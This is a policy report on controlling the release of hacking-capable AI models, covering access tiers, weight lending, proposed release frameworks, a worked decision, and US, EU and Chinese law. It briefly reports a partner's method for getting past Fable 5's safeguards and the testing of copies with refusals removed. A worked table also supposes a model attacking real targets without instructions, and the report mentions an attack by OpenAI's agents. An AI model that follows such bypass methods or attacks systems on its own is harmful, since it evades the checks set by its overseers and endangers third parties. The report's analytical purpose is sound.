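| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference for this kind of work because the model itself still refused. The figures don't cover ordinary defensive tasks, for which OpenAI recommends Blue, but they show that deciding whom to admit to Red matters far more than deciding whom to admit to Blue, and deserves much stricter checks.

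OpenAI's controls include identity checks, monitoring, limits on permitted uses and signed legal statements. Since September, individual users have also needed a physical security key, which makes an account harder to steal or share. Someone who wants to sell access can still run other people's requests themselves, so OpenAI also has to watch for unusual use. It may restrict the most permissive models for customers whose requests it does not store, or who come through another company's platform. A hospital or law firm may therefore have to choose between privacy and the best defensive tools.

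OpenAI's researchers used the model with reduced safeguards and found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could give an intruder extra privileges. They also found two flaws in Chrome that an attacker could combine, and Google fixed the more serious one.

OpenAI works through security firms and consultancies to reach defenders who cannot run such a model themselves. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that the approved partner keeps the access and uses it on a customer's behalf, within agreed limits. This gives OpenAI fewer companies to check, but the customer has to pay a partner. In September, OpenAI also promised $1 billion to help under-resourced defenders. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*, this is credit for OpenAI's own products, meant to last six months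 and available first in the United States. A water company that builds its defences on the free credit may find it expensive to switch to another provider.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

The US government took part in choosing the first users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In June 2026 two White House offices asked the company to limit the model to a small group before any wider release. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the government's first such request to an American company before a launch. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI agreed and began the preview on 26 June with around 20 organisations, which it did not name.

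It is not clear who made the final choice. Press reports describe the organisations as government-approved, while OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had told the government they were taking part. An organisation left out of the preview would not have known whether to complain to OpenAI or the White House. OpenAI objected to making this kind of process permanent, arguing that it keeps good tools from defenders and foreign partners.

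After technical tests and talks, the White House cleared a general release for 9 July, according to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026). The preview therefore lasted only thirteen days. That may be enough to test filters and find out whether they block honest users, which was one of OpenAI's stated aims, but it is slightly less than the two weeks that maintainers needed on average to fix one serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. In September, OpenAI gave selected Daybreak members GPT-6 Astra only days before its public release, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A head start that short helps defenders prepare to use the model but leaves them little time to repair flaws.

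### Research access and lent weights

Özcan and colleagues suggest two ways to let outside researchers study a model's internal calculations. Researchers could work in a sandbox, a closed environment where they experiment on the model without receiving the weights. Or the developer could let approved researchers download the weights, as some medical databases do with genetic and health records. These databases admit only trusted users and hold them to security standards.

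The checks can draw on those used for medical data, but a leaked model can endanger people who had nothing to do with the study. The risk also grows with every borrower. If each of 50 laboratories independently has a 1% chance of leaking the file, the chance that at least one does is 39%. A developer could mark each copy to trace leaks, but this would only help it punish the borrower afterwards. A sandbox is therefore the better choice for a dangerous model unless the research cannot be done there. A public institute could choose the researchers so that the developer cannot exclude its critics.

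A developer that plans to release weights after a delay can widen access in the meantime. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 by opening a hosted service after its security partners' tests and before it released the weights. A fixed release date is easy to announce and hard to postpone quietly. But it can arrive before the repairs are finished, so a developer should also state the conditions that must be met before release.

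### Proposals for deciding by tier

Several proposals try to make these choices less dependent on each company's judgement.

| Proposal | What it sorts | Where it draws the lines | What it leaves vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Özcan and colleagues | Models, by how safe their developers can show them to be | Most stay open; above a safety threshold, only approved researchers may download; a few may be too dangerous for any open tier | The thresholds, which government safety institutes would have to set |
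| Tse and colleagues | Releases, into green, yellow and red zones | Green: publish. Yellow: restrict or release in stages. Red: suspend | How to combine the four factors behind the decision |
| Zhang | Attackers, by six attributes such as skill and money | Several levels for each attribute | How much risk is acceptable, and when to use staged release |

The framework by Tse and colleagues is the most detailed of the three. It treats a release as too dangerous when the setting, the likely attackers and the model's abilities together exceed society's capacity to cope. It has no formula and relies on a "holistic judgment", so two honest assessors could put the same model in different zones. Judging a release by the resilience of the society that receives it is also difficult, because published weights reach every country at once. Attacks that British banks could withstand may be ruinous for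 hospitals elsewhere that have no security staff.

The framework also bases the amount of testing a release needs on how capable it is compared with closed models. A release that exceeds them needs the most thorough evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below them needs much less, which saves small developers a lot of work. But as closed models improve, a model "well below" the frontier can still be very dangerous, so the comparison should not replace testing what the model can do.

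Zhang doesn't offer a rule for release, but the other two proposals both need the description of attackers that this classification provides.

### A worked decision

Suppose a company has built a model that is strong at hacking, weak in biology and six months ahead of the best open-weight model. All the figures below are invented.

The company first describes the attackers. For hacking, it considers a criminal group with one good programmer, £20,000 and three months. For biology, it considers a lone novice and a small team with a trained biologist. It then removes the model's refusals and trains separate copies to be as dangerous as possible.

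The biology copy scores lower than the best open-weight model on virology questions, and neither kind of attacker plans better with the copy than with the open-weight model. Publishing the weights would therefore add little biological danger.

The hacking copy takes over a well-defended test network in eight runs out of ten, and the best open-weight model never does. Ten runs are too few to measure the success rates precisely, but chance is very unlikely to explain so large a gap. Since anyone could remove the refusals from published weights, the company should not publish them now.

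The company still has to choose between hosted access for everyone and access only for vetted users. Suppose outside testers spend two weeks attacking the hosted version's filters and get help with 40% of the harmful tasks they try. That result favors vetted access. If the company improves the filters and new testers succeed with only 1%, it can open the filtered version to everyone and keep the unfiltered one for approved defenders.

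The company also needs to know whether defenders can fix the flaws they find within the six months. Its partners find 2,000 serious flaws in common software and repair 100 a week, which takes 20 weeks and leaves users about six weeks to install the updates. If they repaired only 50 a week, 700 flaws would remain when a comparable open-weight model was due. In that case, the company should pay for more repair work before recruiting more people to look for flaws.

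The tier proposals don't settle this case. The framework of Tse and colleagues probably puts the model in the yellow zone, but an assessor who thought it crossed a red line for hacking would suspend the release. Özcan and colleagues might let approved researchers download the weights. The company should offer them a sandbox instead, because a single leak would deprive defenders of the rest of their six months.

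| Finding | What it points to |
|---|---|
| The altered copies are no more dangerous than existing open-weight models | Publication |
| The hacking copy is much more dangerous, but the hosted filters hold | Hosted access for everyone, with vetted access to the unfiltered version |
| The hacking copy is much more dangerous, and the filters fail | Vetted access only |
| The biology copy also gives real help with a contagious virus | Separate vetting for biologists, and no publication even after the software repairs |
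| The model attacks real targets without instructions | Closely monitored internal testing until the company understands why |

The company should reconsider its decision if circumstances change. If another company publishes an equally capable model, withholding this one no longer protects much, and the company can consider publishing. If someone finds a general way around the filters, the company should return to vetted access. If a new training method or tool makes the model better at biology, the company has to repeat its biology tests. A theft of the weights would be a reason to give more defenders access quickly, since the thief already has the model.

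The company should also set a date to review the restriction, so that it does not continue by default. Six months would be too long to wait. In early June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, but GLM-5.3 arrived less than three months later with public weights and some of the same hacking abilities.

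## Giving a restriction the force of law

A developer's terms of access do not bind its competitors. A government needs a law to stop another company from publishing an equally dangerous model. As of December 2026, the United States has no statute written for this purpose, and its officials have relied mainly on export controls. These controls work fairly well for weights stored on a company's servers, but hardly at all for weights that anyone can already download. It is doubtful whether they work for customers who use a model over the internet.

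### From monitoring to an unenforced rule

In July 2024 NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that had studied foreign military uses of open models, advised the government not to restrict the publication of weights for the time being, but to collect and evaluate evidence about the risks and be ready to act if the danger grew. This was reasonable advice for the models of 2024, and NTIA gave it 21 months before any model took over AISI's simulated corporate network. But monitoring helps only if someone has the power to act on a warning, and NTIA's report could not create that power.

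The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before it left office. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also created an export category for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Published weights were exempt, so a company needed a licence to send its weights to certain foreign firms but could publish them without one. The exemption had some justification, since export law generally leaves published information alone and no open-weight model was then near the threshold. But it gave developers that wanted to avoid the paperwork a reason to publish.

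The threshold would also have become outdated. Training computation is commonly estimated at six operations per token for each weight in use. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights at a time. If Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the total was about 1.9 × 10^25 operations, less than a fifth of the threshold. The rule would not have covered an American company's model of the same size, trained in the same way, even without the exemption for published weights.

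The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It repealed the rule in November 2026, in the same document that restricted renting chips to Chinese companies.

### The order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5

An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for AI companies and the government to cooperate on releasing frontier models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before exporting or transferring Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person, in any country. The requirement covered foreigners in the United States who were not permanent residents, and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

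*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department can inform a single company by letter that a particular export now requires a licence, without first publishing a rule and inviting comments. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so within hours it shut down both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

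The two sides disagreed about what had prompted the order. According to David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI chief, a partner trusted by both the company and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon. Sacks said that the method could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any trick. The law firm Steptoe adds that in one case the model also showed how to exploit a flaw.

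Much of both accounts could be true, because people have to find a flaw before they can either repair or exploit it. The more useful question was one of marginal risk, namely whether the method let people do anything with Fable that they could not already do with a model such as GPT-5.5. Anthropic said it did not. The letter gave no details of the government's concern, so outsiders had no official finding to compare with Anthropic's answer.

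On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He exempted no one from the requirement for Fable 5, the version for the general public. The department withdrew the whole order on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards, including a new filter that the department's AI laboratory tested.

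### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have been trying to control: the weights, the model's answers, and any use of the model.

Export law fits weights best, because someone who receives them has the technology itself. But customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a control on the weights alone would have applied mainly to Anthropic's foreign employees. It could have kept some of the people best able to repair the safeguards away from the model.

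It is less clear that the model as a whole counts as technology. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department did not name any such item in its letter and had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department's regulations list "models" as a form that technology can take, but that wording goes back to at least 1996.

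To restrict customers inside the United States, the department needed the idea of a deemed export. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that applying this to someone who types a question and gets an answer is a considerable stretch. The customer never sees the weights or the design. In 2016 the department itself said that potential access to technology alone is not a release. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that its members thought the existing law did not go that far.

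The government's best reply is that hosted use allows distillation. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* also argues more broadly that export law has always covered software and intangible technology, and that a frontier model is the kind of capability this law exists to control. Harvard Law Review counters the distillation argument by comparing a model's answers to the machine-readable form of an ordinary program. The rules on deemed exports exclude that form, even though an engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. Preventing distillation would also have required only a much narrower order. The three Chinese companies that Anthropic accused in February had collected over 16 million exchanges between them, so a limit on bulk use would have addressed the danger without cutting off users such as a translator in Lisbon.

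Another theory is that particular answers count as technology. If Fable wrote a working program for breaking into a network, that program might count as information needed to use a controlled item, and sending it abroad would then be an export. This avoids the difficulty over access, because the customer receives the answer. But it supports a rule covering only dangerous answers, and the department had restricted the models regardless of what users asked. Under this theory, a blanket order could be justified only if Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from the rest, which the two sides disputed.

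The letter cited two legal grounds. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other concerns exports that may end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the second ground had some factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but knows of no case of the department using it before against every foreigner.

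The courts may never decide whether the order was lawful. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to cancel it, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The department withdrew the order a week later, and American courts usually decline to rule on orders that are no longer in force. Other AI companies therefore still do not know whether they could receive a similar order.

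### What the case shows about the government as gatekeeper

Supporters of government control can point to the speed of the order. Few companies would withdraw their newest product on a Friday evening because of one partner's report, and a government may know things about foreign hackers that it cannot share with companies. The order also got results, since Fable came back with a new filter. If the danger had been as grave as Sacks said, 18 days without two models would have been a minor loss.

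The way the department used its power was much worse. Anthropic had already spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, AISI and private testers, and none of them had found a way around the safeguards that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order as vindicating the Pentagon's earlier break with Anthropic. Steptoe reports that Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the same administration, could not tell whether the motive was hostility to the company or extreme caution about security. No one else outside the government could tell either, which is a serious fault in a gatekeeper even if its motives are good.

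*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the order was hard to sustain while comparable abilities were available elsewhere. This is the marginal-risk objection again, since restricting one of several similar models mostly moves customers and attackers to the others.

Few of the critics objected to government control as such. In *On Fable and Export Controls*, the security researchers of AI Village accept that states may regulate their companies and ask for a more grounded and transparent process. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a statute. Rozenshtein thinks Congress has to write standards and a procedure if Washington is going to switch models on and off. A sensible statute would require officials to describe the danger in writing, compare it with the danger from models already on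 sale, and defend the order before a judge within days. The order should lapse unless they renew it. An emergency order could still take effect the same evening.

The order was effective because Anthropic had kept the weights. If Fable had been an open-weight model, the company could not have switched it off.

### What the law can still reach after publication

Export controls fail after model weights are published, partly because the regulations exempt widely disseminated software. Congress or the Commerce Department could narrow that exemption, but a licence requirement would not retrieve copies already distributed. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that the controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

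Applying export controls before publication has a different problem. A company that needs a licence for foreign users has to find out who is downloading the file, so it cannot let just anyone download it. An article in Just Security therefore argues that export controls on open models would destroy the core of open access while doing little about misuse at home. Both points are right. A rule against exports is in effect a rule against publication, and a government that wants one should defend it as such. The rule also would not cover a criminal in the United States who uses a copy obtained there, because nothing has been exported.

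| Legal tool | What it can reach | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Export licence for weights | Private transfers to foreign companies, governments and staff | Published copies; misuse at home |
| Export licence for hosted use | Foreign customers, if the courts accept that use is an export | Open-weight models that people run themselves |
| Approval before release | A domestic developer's plan to publish | Foreign developers; earlier releases |
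| Duties on companies that host or distribute models | Large download sites and cloud services | Copies on private machines |
| Sanctions | A foreign developer's payments, customers and partners | Anyone who already has the file |
| Controls on chips | The training of future models | Models that already exist |

Duties on hosts deserve more attention. Few people own the sixteen H200 chips that Kimi K3 needs, so most of its users depend on a cloud company, which can check customers and respond to complaints. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which calls on the government to abandon export controls that do not achieve their aims, argues that the firms providing access to models are often in the best position to act. Duties on hosts work less well for small models, and a host outside the country can ignore them.

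### Proposals to restrict Chinese models

According to Tech Policy Press, some US officials suggested in the summer of 2026 that they were about to restrict Chinese open-weight models in retaliation for the alleged distillation of American ones. In September an article on the legal site Lawfare described a possible plan to make companies liable for hosting such models, and quoted the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that sanctions were "on the table". In its July letter, the industry was trying to prevent such restrictions.

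Export controls are an odd tool for restricting Chinese models, because the models come from abroad. A 2019 executive order on foreign threats to American communications technology fits better because its purpose is to control imports, which is why Harvard Law Review rejects it as a basis for the action against Fable. But the order relies on emergency powers, and the Berman Amendment stops the president from using those powers to regulate "informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this limit when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. If weights count as informational materials, a ban on Chinese models could fail for the same reason. Congress would avoid that problem if it made hosts liable by statute.

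A ban would do little against misuse. Criminals could keep using the copies they have, or download new ones from a site abroad, while hospitals and software companies that obey the law would lose cheap models. Hugging Face would have lost the model it used to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents. The rivalry argument supports a ban somewhat more strongly. Chinese companies would lose customers, and American users would be protected if the models had hidden faults. A rule covering only government agencies and operators of power stations would deal with most of the risk from hidden faults, and far fewer users would lose access to the models.

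Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether anyone could implement a general ban. It would be hard to apply one to the huge number of altered versions of models. Many have different names from the originals, so an American company might break the law without knowing where its model came from. If the ban covered only models under their original names, a host could avoid it by slightly retraining a model and renaming it.

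### Whether publishing weights is protected speech

A rule that stops an American developer from publishing its weights may also violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The nearest precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. Export rules required permission from the State Department, which refused it. Bernstein sued, and a district court held that both the paper and the source code were speech and that requiring a permit unconstitutionally restrained publication. In 1999 an appeal panel agreed by two votes to one, but the appeal court withdrew the panel's ruling to hear the case again. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the case left no binding appellate precedent.

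Lawyers disagree about whether weights resemble Snuffle. An article in Lawfare argues that there is no general right to publish them. The court in Bernstein's case relied on the fact that people write and read source code and can use it to explain ideas to one another. Nobody writes weights, and a list of 2.8 trillion numbers explains very little to a reader. Another Lawfare article argues that because language models are made from human expression and produce more of it, the models themselves have a strong claim to count as pure speech. If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a restriction serves a compelling purpose and goes no further than necessary.

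Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a position between these two. A chatbot may name a best Beatle that neither its user nor anybody at the company would choose, so it is hard to say who is speaking to whom. But the article accepts that some laws about weights could still be unconstitutional, presumably including one that banned models for the political opinions they expressed. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) examines the same problem, which depends largely on whether a court regards weights as expression or as a working machine. They are partly both, since a researcher may publish weights as part of a scientific discussion, so that others can check a finding, and a criminal may download the same weights to use the model.

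Because the answer is uncertain, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system from the start. Courts developed such protections in the 1960s, when some cities and states licensed films. The censor had to decide quickly, carry the burden of proof, and get a prompt ruling from a judge to forbid a film. For model weights, this might mean that a developer could publish unless the government went to court within, say, 60 days with test results showing a specific danger. Such a rule would probably have a fair chance of surviving even strict scrutiny, because preventing a pandemic is about as compelling a purpose as a government can have. A ban on all weights above a certain size would be much harder to defend, since it would also cover models that tests had shown to be harmless.

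### Federal testing and the bills in Congress

After June the Trump administration began reviewing frontier models before their release, starting with GPT-5.6. By October it had a framework for these reviews but had not published it. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Conner (2026) lists questions that outsiders could not answer, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters a great deal for safety because Britain's AISI, which has produced much of the best evidence on hacking, needs early access to American models to do that work.

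Companies that publish weights would like to be exempt from such a review. Tech Policy Press agrees with them that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but denies that this entitles them to an exemption from requirements to reduce risk. This distinction is sound because developers cannot withdraw weights once they are published. Government testers can examine a published model without asking permission, but by then they can only warn people. Exempting open models would limit government review to releases that developers can still withdraw.

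Three bills would give the review a legal basis, but none is law yet. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) finds that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing system, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Senator Adam Schiff, Democrat | Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican | Representative Lori Trahan, Democrat |
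| Status in early December 2026 | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft | Revision of a bill from July |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations |
| Release | Forbidden until the regulator approves | Models must meet government standards; the Commerce Secretary can block a release | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model |
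| Likely effect on open weights | A refusal would come before publication, while it can still work | The same, and tests would begin before a company used the model internally | Depends on officials noticing the danger before publication |

The last row assumes that each law would count posting weights on a website as a release. The tests matter as much as that definition, and a law should require testers to examine altered copies of open-weight models, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

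SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The developer of an open-weight model might then have to pay for harm caused by a copy that someone else had retrained. Congress could limit the liability to behaviour that the developer's own tests should have revealed. Without a limit of this kind, few American companies would risk publishing a capable model's weights, and the bill would in effect ban their release.

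Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three and object mainly to its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking by four to seven months. If that gap holds, they will match today's best closed models about a year before those measures apply, even if Congress passes the bill tomorrow.

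The FRONTIER Act has changed considerably since Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, introduced it on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes a bill meant to replace differing state rules on audits, incident reports and risk assessments with uniform national ones. Trahan, one of the original cosponsors, now leads the revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined. Of the three bills, only SAFE has a Republican backer, so all of them may have difficulty passing Congress.

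The bills also cannot stop foreign companies from releasing models abroad, however they are drafted. An American regulator can refuse permission to Amazon or Reflection AI, but Moonshot does not need its permission to publish a model in Beijing.

### Open models under European law

The European Union already has binding rules in its AI Act, passed in 2024, which exempts open models from some requirements. A developer that releases a general-purpose model under a free licence, with its weights and a description of its design, does not have to prepare the technical documents that developers of closed models must prepare for regulators and business customers. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

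The relief ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. By the estimate above, Kimi K3 used nearly twice that. The developer of such a model has to test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not it publishes the weights. Europe's threshold therefore covers Kimi K3, which would have fallen far below the threshold in the American rule of 2025. But the threshold measures how much computing went into a model, not how dangerous the model is, and it will cover more and more harmless models as computing gets cheaper. The Act lets the European Commission adjust the threshold.

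Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers and require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such an order is effective for a hosted model, but recalling an open-weight model could remove the file only from the developer's page and European hosts, and copies people had already downloaded would remain. The duty to test before release therefore matters more for open models than any later penalty.

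### China's draft export controls

In August 2026, Webster found no settled Chinese policy on open weights. He noted that China's 2023 generative AI regulation commits the state to giving development and security equal emphasis, and that officials insist on having both even when they conflict.

On 16 October Beijing published draft export controls that cover some AI models but exclude hosted access. The think tank CNAS, in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, treats the draft as a sign that China may be moving away from its long embrace of open models. Publishing weights makes them available abroad, so a Chinese company that needed an export licence for a model could hardly publish its weights without one. It could still sell hosted access to customers abroad without a licence.

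This is nearly the reverse of the American order in June, which restricted hosted use. The Chinese version makes more sense, because hosting keeps the weights in China, earns money, and lets the developer cut off a customer. It would also reduce the danger of misuse if Chinese companies monitored their services well. Foreign users would lose privacy and independence, because their requests would go to servers within reach of the Chinese state. A hospital that now runs Qwen on its own machines could keep its current version, but it might not get the next one.

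The draft may change before it takes effect, and its impact will depend on which models the final list includes. If the list covers only the most capable ones, China will have adopted roughly the restriction that supporters of the misuse argument want, even if its reasons are different. American companies could then hold back a dangerous model with less fear that a Chinese competitor would publish an equal one a few months later. The two governments would also have something specific to negotiate about, since each would already be deciding which models may leave the country.
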